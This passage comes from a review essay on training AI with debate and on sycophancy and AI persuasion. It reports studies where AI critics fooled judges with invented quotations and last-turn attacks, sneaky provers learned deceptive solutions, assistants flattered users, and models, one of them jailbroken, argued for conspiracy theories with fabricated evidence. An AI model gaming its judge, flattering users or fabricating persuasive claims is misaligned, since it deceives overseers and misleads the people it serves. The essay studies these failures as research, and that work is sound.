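Even with the limit, the critic did not become honest. Its usual instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, and it behaved the same way as a critic told to find the strongest evidence against the solution. It pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems and used bold type and capital letters.

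Brown-Cohen and Kenton would tolerate some lying by the critic. After training, developers would keep only the solver's first answer, so the critic's lies do no harm if the solver still learns to answer correctly. They worry more that a word limit strict enough to prevent hacking may also stop the critic from explaining a subtle error.

A weaker judge made the problem worse. When the researchers turned off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than fifty words, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made this judge more reliable and raised the solver's accuracy almost to its level with the normal judge and no reply. But the solver's replies also relied on capital letters and accusations. With the normal judge, letting the solver reply did not help.

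In a separate experiment, the researchers encouraged honesty by rewarding the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, but the critic improved only slowly. When they rewarded it simply for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so reasonably well. Learning to recognize the truth was therefore much easier for the critic than learning to convince this judge of it.

### How accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse

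A concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss had a less reassuring result. It trained Qwen3 models with 30 billion parameters as solver and critic, with a much smaller Llama model as the judge. The solver became more accurate than one trained without a critic, but the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In a longer format, it first agreed that the solution looked right and then denounced it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

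These two trends are compatible, because the solver learns from the difference in reward between right and wrong solutions. Suppose 80% of solutions are correct, and a harsh critic leads the judge to accept 10% of the correct ones and 5% of the incorrect ones. The judge is right only 27% of the time, but a correct solution is still twice as likely to be rewarded as an incorrect one. A little more training would therefore still make correct solutions more common, by the mean-gap condition described earlier. But the judge's verdicts would be nearly useless to a developer who wanted to use them directly.

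Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcome partly to easier problems. The Qwen model could already solve and check most of them, so the experimenters handicapped it by limiting each response to 768 tokens. Some of its improvement may therefore have come from learning to work within that limit. When most solutions are correct, a critic also has few real errors to find and more to gain from inventing them. The 768 tokens also allow a much longer attack than 150 words. The published curves come from one run of each method, so chance could have contributed.

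### Whether the critic needs to be trained

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N selection to imitate debate training without changing any model. For each of 28 difficult problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal proof, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 criticisms of each solution. A weaker model scored each solution with each of its criticisms. The researchers could then calculate which solution would win if the solver, the critic or both chose their most successful attempts.

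Without a critic, choosing the programming solutions that the judge liked best lowered their accuracy. Adding a critic removed this decline, but choosing the most damaging of ten criticisms instead of an ordinary one barely changed average accuracy. Letting the solver reply helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on proofs.

Kenton and colleagues found nearly the opposite. In their preliminary experiments, using a critic that did not train alongside the solver was no better than using no critic.

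Best-of-N selects arguments one problem at a time, while training can discover a trick that works on all of them. Kenton and colleagues found that skill at persuading the judge transferred to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses stay much the same from one problem to the next, while the mathematics changes. A solver trained for a long time against a fixed critic could likewise learn what the critic tends to miss.

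In the best-of-N study, each solution's score was an average over all 50 criticisms, whereas each solution in the Gemini experiment usually faced only one. This averaging also made the ordinary critic stronger than it sounds, and according to a follow-up comment on the post, it accounts for most of the critic's benefit. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that the best-of-N study was also too small to rule out a modest benefit from a better critic.

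Results varied between problems, depending on whether the critic could find a case where the program failed. One program used a guessed formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point in a network. After reading an ordinary criticism that covered several cases but found no failure, the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. The winning criticism used a network of two points joined to a central starting point. According to this criticism, the formula gives 6 when the answer is 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

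The correct answer is 5, because it takes one step to reach the first outer point and an average of four more to reach the other. The program was wrong, so the judge's verdict was correct, but the criticism that selection favoured contained an arithmetic error.

### Selecting for persuasion or for truth

Reedi and colleagues compared debate instructions selected for winning with instructions selected for helping the judge find the right answer. They also measured the *generalization gap*, which is judge accuracy on the questions used for selection minus accuracy on new questions. A large positive gap is a sign of overfitting, meaning that the instructions suit the selection questions in ways that don't carry over to new ones.

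| Questions used for selection | Model size (parameters) | Gap when selected for persuasion | Gap when selected for truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 billion | −2.3 points | 11.7 points |
| 3 | 32 billion | 1.5 points | 3.3 points |
| 3 | 72 billion | −7.1 points | 2.6 points |
| 100 | 7 billion | −0.4 points | 0.2 points |
| 100 | 32 billion | −0.3 points | −1.9 points |
| 100 | 72 billion | −0.4 points | 2.8 points |

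Reedi and colleagues conclude that competition to persuade produces reasoning that transfers better. But their largest difference, about 14 points, comes from selection on only three questions, and most of it disappears with 100 questions. A simpler explanation is that selection for persuasion never uses the correct answers, so it has no direct way to raise accuracy specifically on the questions used for selection. We would therefore expect a small gap in accuracy between those questions and new ones even if the debaters learned nothing useful about reasoning.

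### Rewarding solutions that a weaker model can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used known answers differently, to keep correcting the judge. A large model from the GPT-4 family, the *prover*, solved grade-school mathematics problems. It earned rewards for convincing a smaller model, the *verifier*, with correct solutions when playing a "helpful" role and with incorrect ones when playing a "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions from that round and earlier ones. The helpful and sneaky provers never replied to each other, and the sneaky one acted as an opponent only by supplying mistakes for the next verifier to learn from.

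Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to find errors that the verifier would accept. This happened when the verifier's training compute was between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's. A much smaller verifier made training unstable, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

The researchers also asked people to judge solutions in 45 seconds. Training a prover only for correctness made its solutions long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people judged them less accurately. The helpful prover learned to solve many more problems, while its solutions stayed as easy to judge as before training. It still solved fewer than the prover trained only for correctness, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*.

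The sneaky prover's solutions became harder for people to judge, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The same training therefore made correct solutions clearer and wrong ones more deceptive. Developers can choose to use only the helpful role, but they can separate the two roles in training only because they know which answers are correct.

In another version, the researchers removed the two roles and rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier. They let each round continue until fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were correct, then used its solutions to train the next verifier. Later rounds generally took longer to reach that point, and with some medium-sized verifiers, the prover's accuracy eventually stayed above the threshold for 8,000 training steps. However, another pilot study with similar flaws found that people became no better at judging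 the prover's solutions.

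## Sycophancy in preference data and deployed assistants

Commercial assistants also learn from judges' ratings, but most of the people who rate their answers have no answer key and don't see an opponent's reply. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) was the first systematic study of whether these ratings favour agreement over correction.

In the first tests, five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta tended to praise an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and often repeated users' mistakes about who had written a poem. Many also abandoned correct answers when the user questioned them. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

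### What raters and reward models prefer

To test whether human feedback could be responsible for sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which paid workers chose the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A regression then estimated how each feature affected the workers' choices with the others held constant. Agreement was consistently among the most predictive features, and truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, but no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points.

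A harder test used 266 common misconceptions. For each one, the researchers had a model generate 4,096 responses agreeing with the user and kept the one that a reward model scored as most convincing. They then used the reward model behind Claude 2 to compare that response with a correction. The agreeing response scored higher 95% of the time when the correction gave no explanation. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the agreeing response, but on the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower 45% of the time.

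Paid workers also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably for harder misconceptions. They could not look anything up, but they were judging someone else's mistake, whereas users often rate answers to their own questions.

Sharma and colleagues also used the Claude 2 reward model to choose among 4,096 responses from a model told to agree with the user. This made the chosen answers more truthful on average, but on the hardest misconceptions about 75% of them still failed to correct the user, compared with about 25% for a perfect selector. For roughly half of these misconceptions, then, the responses included a truthful answer that the reward model did not choose.

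Some kinds of sycophancy, including repeating users' mistakes, increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Best-of-N selection with the same reward model made a different model repeat users' mistakes less often. Under the covariance theorems, training and best-of-N can have opposite effects, but the different starting models could also explain the result. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so it can't have been the only cause.

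### When agreement is deserved

Agreeing with a correct claim is not sycophancy, so in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded both how strongly each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They examined HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset in which people in five countries chose among four responses.

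| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred response agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. The HH-RLHF figure is close to what the six-point effect in the earlier study would imply.

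The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. In both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the preferred response to a valid factual claim was the more agreeable one 14 to 15 percentage points more often than it was the less agreeable one. For invalid claims about morality or personal relationships, that margin was only 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, and Community Alignment slightly favoured disagreement. Chatbot Arena was the exception, favouring agreement by 23.4 points.

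These results make it unlikely that human feedback teaches flattery simply because people like to hear that they are right. Many raters rewarded an assistant for correctly confirming something. But a reward model that can't distinguish valid claims from invalid ones may learn to reward agreement in general. The datasets also consist mostly of ordinary responses, while strong optimization favours exceptional ones. The test with the most convincing of 4,096 agreeing responses comes closer to strong optimization. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on the preference data, so they could not measure how much sycophancy these margins would produce.

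The researchers ran a training experiment with AI judges. Claude Opus wrote grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, from a prompt that did not mention sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony still rewarded avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". After training on instructions that emphasized one of 20 such values, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite value. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and 20 randomly chosen values produced differences in both directions.

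### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

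OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, it also endorsed harmful statements. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day.

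None of OpenAI's pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. The trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, preferences between responses and usage. A model trained partly to earn users' approval should do well on such measures even if its advice has become worse.

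Users can also approve of conversations that harm them. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* describes an Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations, which found rare cases where the conversation undermined the user's ability to make decisions. These users initially rated the conversations positively.

OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat bad behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user ratings are good. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when users eventually discover that the advice was bad, but often they never find out.

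The episode is strong evidence that a model can please users in a trial and still be unacceptably sycophantic. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not separate their effects in its accounts.

### How sycophantic are current models?

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 messages to 102 models, including some of the leading ones available in September 2026. Each message described a decision, such as how much money to share with a stranger, and said which option the user was leaning toward. Every model gave, on average, more arguments for that option than against it. The imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024. This measure counts arguments, so a model can score as sycophantic without saying anything false.

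*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but on average the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found a much lower rate in real conversations. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when the user pushed back and 9% otherwise. Anthropic then trained new models on invented scenarios based on these patterns. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, although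 other changes between the two models may have contributed.

These figures are not directly comparable because each study counts something different. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five main ways of measuring sycophancy and criticizes researchers for not testing whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic.

Records of real conversations can show which subjects people raise and how often they push back, which a training experiment cannot. But they don't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or what the person would have done without it. They also don't prove that pushback causes sycophancy. People pushed back more often in conversations about relationships, but something else about those conversations, such as Claude hearing only one side of a dispute, could make it more agreeable.

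Information about the user can also increase sycophancy without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph user profile before questions designed to invite agreement. Across 14 models, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect.

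### Deference to users or to any source

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that much of models' sycophancy comes from a general tendency to revise answers when new information appears in the prompt. The usual explanation is that models agree with users to win their approval. The researchers took multiple-choice questions that four recent models could answer correctly and added a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models followed the claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, but credible outside sources had much more influence than either. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer chose the source's more often than the user's.

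The researchers also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. This made little difference, which is evidence against the idea that models privately reject the user's claim and agree only to please the user. User approval could still be the original cause, since a habit learned from users' ratings could persist when no user will see the answer.

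Reducing sycophancy may also make models less willing to accept good corrections. In a test that included questions the models had initially answered wrongly, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When a credible source made the suggestion, the rates were 27% and 98%. Instructions that made a model less sycophantic also made it less responsive to credible sources. In open models, removing a small set of weights that supported sycophancy had a similar effect.

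*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of small open models at different stages of training to look for the origin of sycophancy. It measured how strongly a model preferred its own answer and how far a claim shifted that preference. Suppose a model prefers its answer by 1 unit of log-odds and a claim shifts the preference by 1.5, so the answer changes. If further training raises these figures to 4 and 3, the model keeps its answer even though the claim now has twice the effect. Counting only changed answers would make the model look less deferential after the further training.

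Models trained only to predict text already deferred to claims in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor's claims than to an unreliable source's. But they mostly kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason or an alternative. Every version with further training gave in to such objections more often, even those whose only further training was imitating example answers. Preference training therefore can't be the only cause of giving in, though some of the example answers may have come from models that had already undergone it.

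### What agreement does to users

An assistant can mislead people without saying anything false if it shows them only evidence that fits what they already think. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, model a user who tells a chatbot their current hypothesis and receives examples chosen to match it. If the user assumes that the examples are a fair sample, each one increases their confidence. But the probability of each hypothesis, averaged over many users, stays the same. If 70 out of 100 people begin with a wrong hypothesis, about 70 should still have one after the conversation, but they will be more certain of it.

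Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people, who had to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. After each guess, GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence. Someone who guessed "numbers increasing by two" might see 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule.

| How the AI chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (100-point scale) |
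|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

In another group, the AI had instructions to praise people but none about choosing sequences, and 11.8% of participants found the rule. The choice of sequences therefore seems to have mattered more than the praise. The uninstructed model may also have chosen sequences to help people check their guesses rather than to please them.

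Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model that either affirmed their actions or did not. People who talked to the affirming model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and rated its responses as higher in quality. Because everyone talked to an AI, the experiment can't show whether the affirming model made people more self-righteous or the other model made them less so.

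Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,510 participants tasks such as investing money, estimating taxes and sharing money with strangers. Each person said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first talked to a chatbot. About 62% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments supported the person's leaning. Even so, it narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by about a fifth, and slightly improved accuracy on tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the gap to widen.

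A more sycophantic chatbot, with 77% of its arguments on the user's side, did not significantly change the gap compared with no AI. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some sycophancy and discount it, but do not fully adjust when a chatbot is more agreeable than usual. People in the number game had less information, because the AI gave them examples rather than arguments on both sides.

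Participants also found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable. The people in the study of personal conflicts preferred the agreeable model, but they were comparing it with a model that did not affirm them at all. Users may like roughly the amount of agreement that current assistants provide. If so, their ratings would discourage developers from making assistants either more flattering or much more candid.

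## Trials of AI persuasion on people

The sycophancy experiments studied chatbots that support what the user already thinks. In other trials, researchers give a chatbot a position to argue, regardless of the listener's view, and measure how much that view changes. In some of these trials, they also check whether the chatbot's claims were accurate.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these trials, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. They had 19 language models argue for 707 political positions in text conversations with British adults. Across three studies, 42,357 people took part a total of 76,977 times. Each person rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The conversations raised final agreement by an average of 9.4 points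 compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

GPT-4o extracted 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and a version with web search scored each one's accuracy. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. About 81% of the claims scored above 50 out of 100, which the study counted as accurate.

These scores apply to the supporting claims, not to the positions themselves. Most questions about taxation or immigration have no established correct answer, so the trial can't show whether people ended up with truer opinions.

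### Selecting the most persuasive replies

To make the models more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a conversation would change the listener's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model generated at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would persuade most. This is best-of-N selection with a reward model trained on changes in people's opinions instead of their ratings.

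With two open Llama 3.1 models, this selection added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3 and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for selection to make much difference.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks replies (Llama models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
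| Training to imitate persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Instruction to fabricate information (largest Llama model) | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

Models can become more persuasive without becoming less accurate. Among open models that the researchers trained for conversation in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Larger models store more information, which probably helps with both. Using a reward model to pick the most persuasive of 12 replies adds no information, and the reward model was not trained to favor accurate replies.

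### More claims, and more false ones

The researchers also instructed some models to tell stories and others to appeal to the listener's moral values, but the most effective instruction was to present facts and evidence. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across instructions, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

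The additional claims were less reliable. When the researchers asked the March 2025 version of GPT-4o for facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. Asking for facts and evidence therefore gave people roughly 15 accurate claims and 10 inaccurate ones per conversation, instead of at most 8 accurate and 2 inaccurate.

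Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training. They used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasion. These conversations moved people 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points if they had initially disagreed. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, of which 30.0% were inaccurate. The average conversation in the study contained 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate.

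Two results suggest that the models did not persuade people by lying. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. And among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. The inaccuracies may instead be a by-product of pushing a model to produce more supporting facts than it can reliably supply, and listeners seem not to notice them.

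Neither part of this explanation is well established. The instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points, so the experiment barely tested the effect of heavy lying. The simulated prosecutors described earlier, which had far more training, did learn to fabricate. The researchers also never varied the number of claims alone, and telling a model to use evidence changes more than that. With the Llama models, the reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, that explains about 0.35 of the 2.3-point gain, so most of the gain must have come from something else.

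If falsehood is only a by-product of optimizing for persuasion, requiring a persuader to be accurate should make it only slightly less persuasive. Experiments on conspiracy theories have tested this, and they also compare arguments for conclusions that are mostly false with arguments against them.

### Arguing against conspiracy theories

In the first of these experiments, the AI argued only for the accurate side. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then spent three rounds responding to that evidence and arguing against the theory, while a control group talked to it about something unrelated. Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first study and by 12.3 points more in the second. Two months later,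 participants in the first study showed no significant change in belief since the conversation.

In 2026, the journal *Science* issued an expression of concern about the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the researchers applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September. The main analyses now include 2,044 believers, and the average reduction in belief is still about 20%. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

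This is good evidence that facts can change beliefs many psychologists had thought resistant to them. But a speaker able to argue equally well for any claim, true or false, would have produced the same result.

### Arguing for them

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, giving it between a 25% and a 75% chance of being true. The researchers randomly assigned a model to argue for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

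The first experiment used a "jailbroken" GPT-4o, retrained to refuse almost nothing, as the persuader. The second used the ordinary GPT-4o. The third also used the ordinary model, but with instructions to make only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth used four newer models. All the experiments except the third explicitly allowed invented evidence on both sides.

| Persuader | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
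|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken GPT-4o | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

When GPT-4o was free to lie, it moved people about as far toward false conclusions as toward true ones on average, with no measurable advantage for truth. The first experiment was large enough to make an advantage of more than about one point unlikely. Being persuaded by such a speaker is therefore almost no evidence that its conclusion is true.

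In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it, a difference the averages don't show. This could mean that truth has an advantage in changing people's minds completely. But the average starting belief was 55, and nobody who started above 60 could rise by 40 points, so the scale may account for part of the gap.

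Listeners didn't seem to recognize the more misleading speaker. In the same experiment, they rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them (4.11 vs. 3.84 on a five-point scale) and said they had learned more from the arguments in favor. Their trust in AI also rose slightly more after hearing those arguments. The listeners had chosen theories they found partly believable, so these results could arise because the model arguing for the theory was also agreeing with them.

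Costello and colleagues also selected participants who were unsure, and truth probably helps an argument least with such people. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, truth had almost no advantage with unsure listeners. Selecting unsure people made the comparison between the two kinds of argument fair, but it excluded people who already had a firm and correct belief to defend.

### What happens when the model has to be accurate

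The instruction to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for conspiracies by almost two-thirds and left the effect of arguing against them roughly unchanged. Part of the reduction came from the conversations, about 15% of those where the model was told to argue for a theory and be accurate, in which it never really argued for the theory and often ended up arguing against it as it laid out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as that of the ordinary GPT-4o.

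This suggests that falsehood helped the persuader, contrary to the result of the political trial. The results may differ because a model can usually find plenty of accurate facts to support a tax policy, so it has little need to invent more. It has fewer to support a false conspiracy theory. GPT-4o was allowed to invent evidence for either side, but its claims were false five times as often when it argued for the theory.

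However, the models that made more false claims weren't always more persuasive. Of the three newer models that argued readily for conspiracies, Claude Opus 4.6 made the smallest share of false claims and raised belief the most. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and they differ in many other ways. The comparison between the ordinary and the accurate GPT-4o also has a weakness, because the researchers recruited the two groups separately, and participants averaged 59 years old in one experiment and 48 in the other.

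A model can mislead people even when it keeps to the facts. In the quarter of conversations where the ordinary GPT-4o's arguments for a conspiracy were most accurate, belief in the conspiracy rose by 11.5 points, close to the overall average. Some of those theories may have had more real evidence behind them, which would have made the model's claims both more accurate and more convincing. But the model may also have been paltering (misleading people with true statements), as Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant did.

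When the researchers told GPT-5.2, the fourth of the newer models, to argue for a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and declined in another 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points among people who were supposed to hear the case for it. In these experiments, then, the advantage of truth depended mainly on what the speaker was willing to say, and much less on the listeners.

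Participants were more discerning about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After they heard the case against the theory, the share willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 points. After Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro or Grok 4 argued for the theory, that share rose by less than 9 points, and none of the three increases was statistically significant. With GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theory anyway, the share fell by 20.8 points. People may be more careful when their reputation is at stake, though nobody in the experiment published anything.

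### Paid quizzes and deceptive explanations

Conspiracy theories are an unusual test because most people have heard of them and few of them are true. The quiz with payments described at the start had checkable answers, and truth had a clear advantage because people already knew many of those answers. According to *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, the language models became less persuasive over repeated interactions, while the human persuaders did not. Quiz takers may have learned to discount the models' style.

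The researchers suggest that the models were more persuasive than people because they expressed more conviction. This method is symmetric, since a speaker can sound certain whether or not the claim is true.

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) tested shorter messages. Participants rated true and false news headlines, first without help and then with an AI system's explanation. Deceptive explanations made people believe false headlines more and true headlines less, and reduced their accuracy by 14 percentage points. Misleading people about true headlines is the harder test, since they might already have known the facts.

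### An opponent and time to check

In all of these trials, people heard one speaker, and nobody pointed out its errors during the conversation. In the studies where people judged two-sided debates, the second speaker usually protected them from much of this harm. Nobody has yet tested a model trained on people's changes of opinion against an equally trained opponent in front of human listeners.

The closest substitute is the correction that Costello and colleagues gave everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy. They told participants that the AI might have used false information, then had GPT-4o rebut its false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. One participant in the second experiment was initially 49% confident that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour. That confidence rose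 to 99% after the participant heard invented evidence and fell to 10% after the correction.

In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case against a conspiracy also got a correction, and their belief stayed low. Rebuttal therefore undid persuasion toward the mostly false conclusions but not toward the mostly true ones, which is what advocates of debate hope for. But the first speaker couldn't reply, and the participants knew that the second was there to correct it, whereas a real opponent would be another speaker with its own reasons to mislead.

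Participants also had little chance to check the models' claims. The newer models wrote about 2,600 words per conversation, including nearly 50 factual claims, and the median conversation lasted under ten minutes. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when it was badly wrong. People were more sceptical when they had a way to verify its information. Scepticism improves accuracy only if people doubt false claims more than true ones, so a trial would need to measure how much they doubt each.

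The trials also don't show whether true beliefs last longer than false ones. In the political study, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, but the political positions had no correct answer. The reduction in conspiracy beliefs lasted two months. There is no comparable figure for people whom an AI persuaded to believe a conspiracy, because the researchers were ethically obliged to correct those beliefs before the participants left.

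## Argument among people in groups, courts and public debate

In the AI trials, a single speaker argued for one side, and nobody else had a different answer to defend. People in a small group who disagree can question each other and reply until they settle on one answer. Psychologists have long given such groups problems with known answers to check whether the winning argument is also right.

### Answers that people can demonstrate

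The psychologist Patrick Laughlin placed group problems on a scale from *intellective* problems, whose answers people can demonstrate within a shared system such as arithmetic or logic, to matters of judgement, such as which of two paintings is better. Laughlin and Ellis (1986) listed what a demonstration requires. The group must share the system and have enough information. Members with wrong answers must be able to recognize the right one when someone proposes it, and the member who has it needs the ability, motivation and time to explain it.

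When these conditions hold, one correct member is often enough for the whole group to answer correctly, a pattern known as *truth wins*. On matters of judgement, groups usually adopt an answer that about two-thirds of members already favour.

The best-known example is a card problem that Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back? The answer is E and 7, but many people choose E and 4. A vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 4 could, because the rule doesn't say what must be behind an even number. Someone who sees this can explain it to the rest of a group in a sentence or two.

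Moshman and Geil (1998), in *Collaborative Reasoning*, gave the task to students working alone and to groups of five or six. Only 9% of the individuals solved it, compared with 75% of the groups. Some groups succeeded even though none of their members had found the answer alone.

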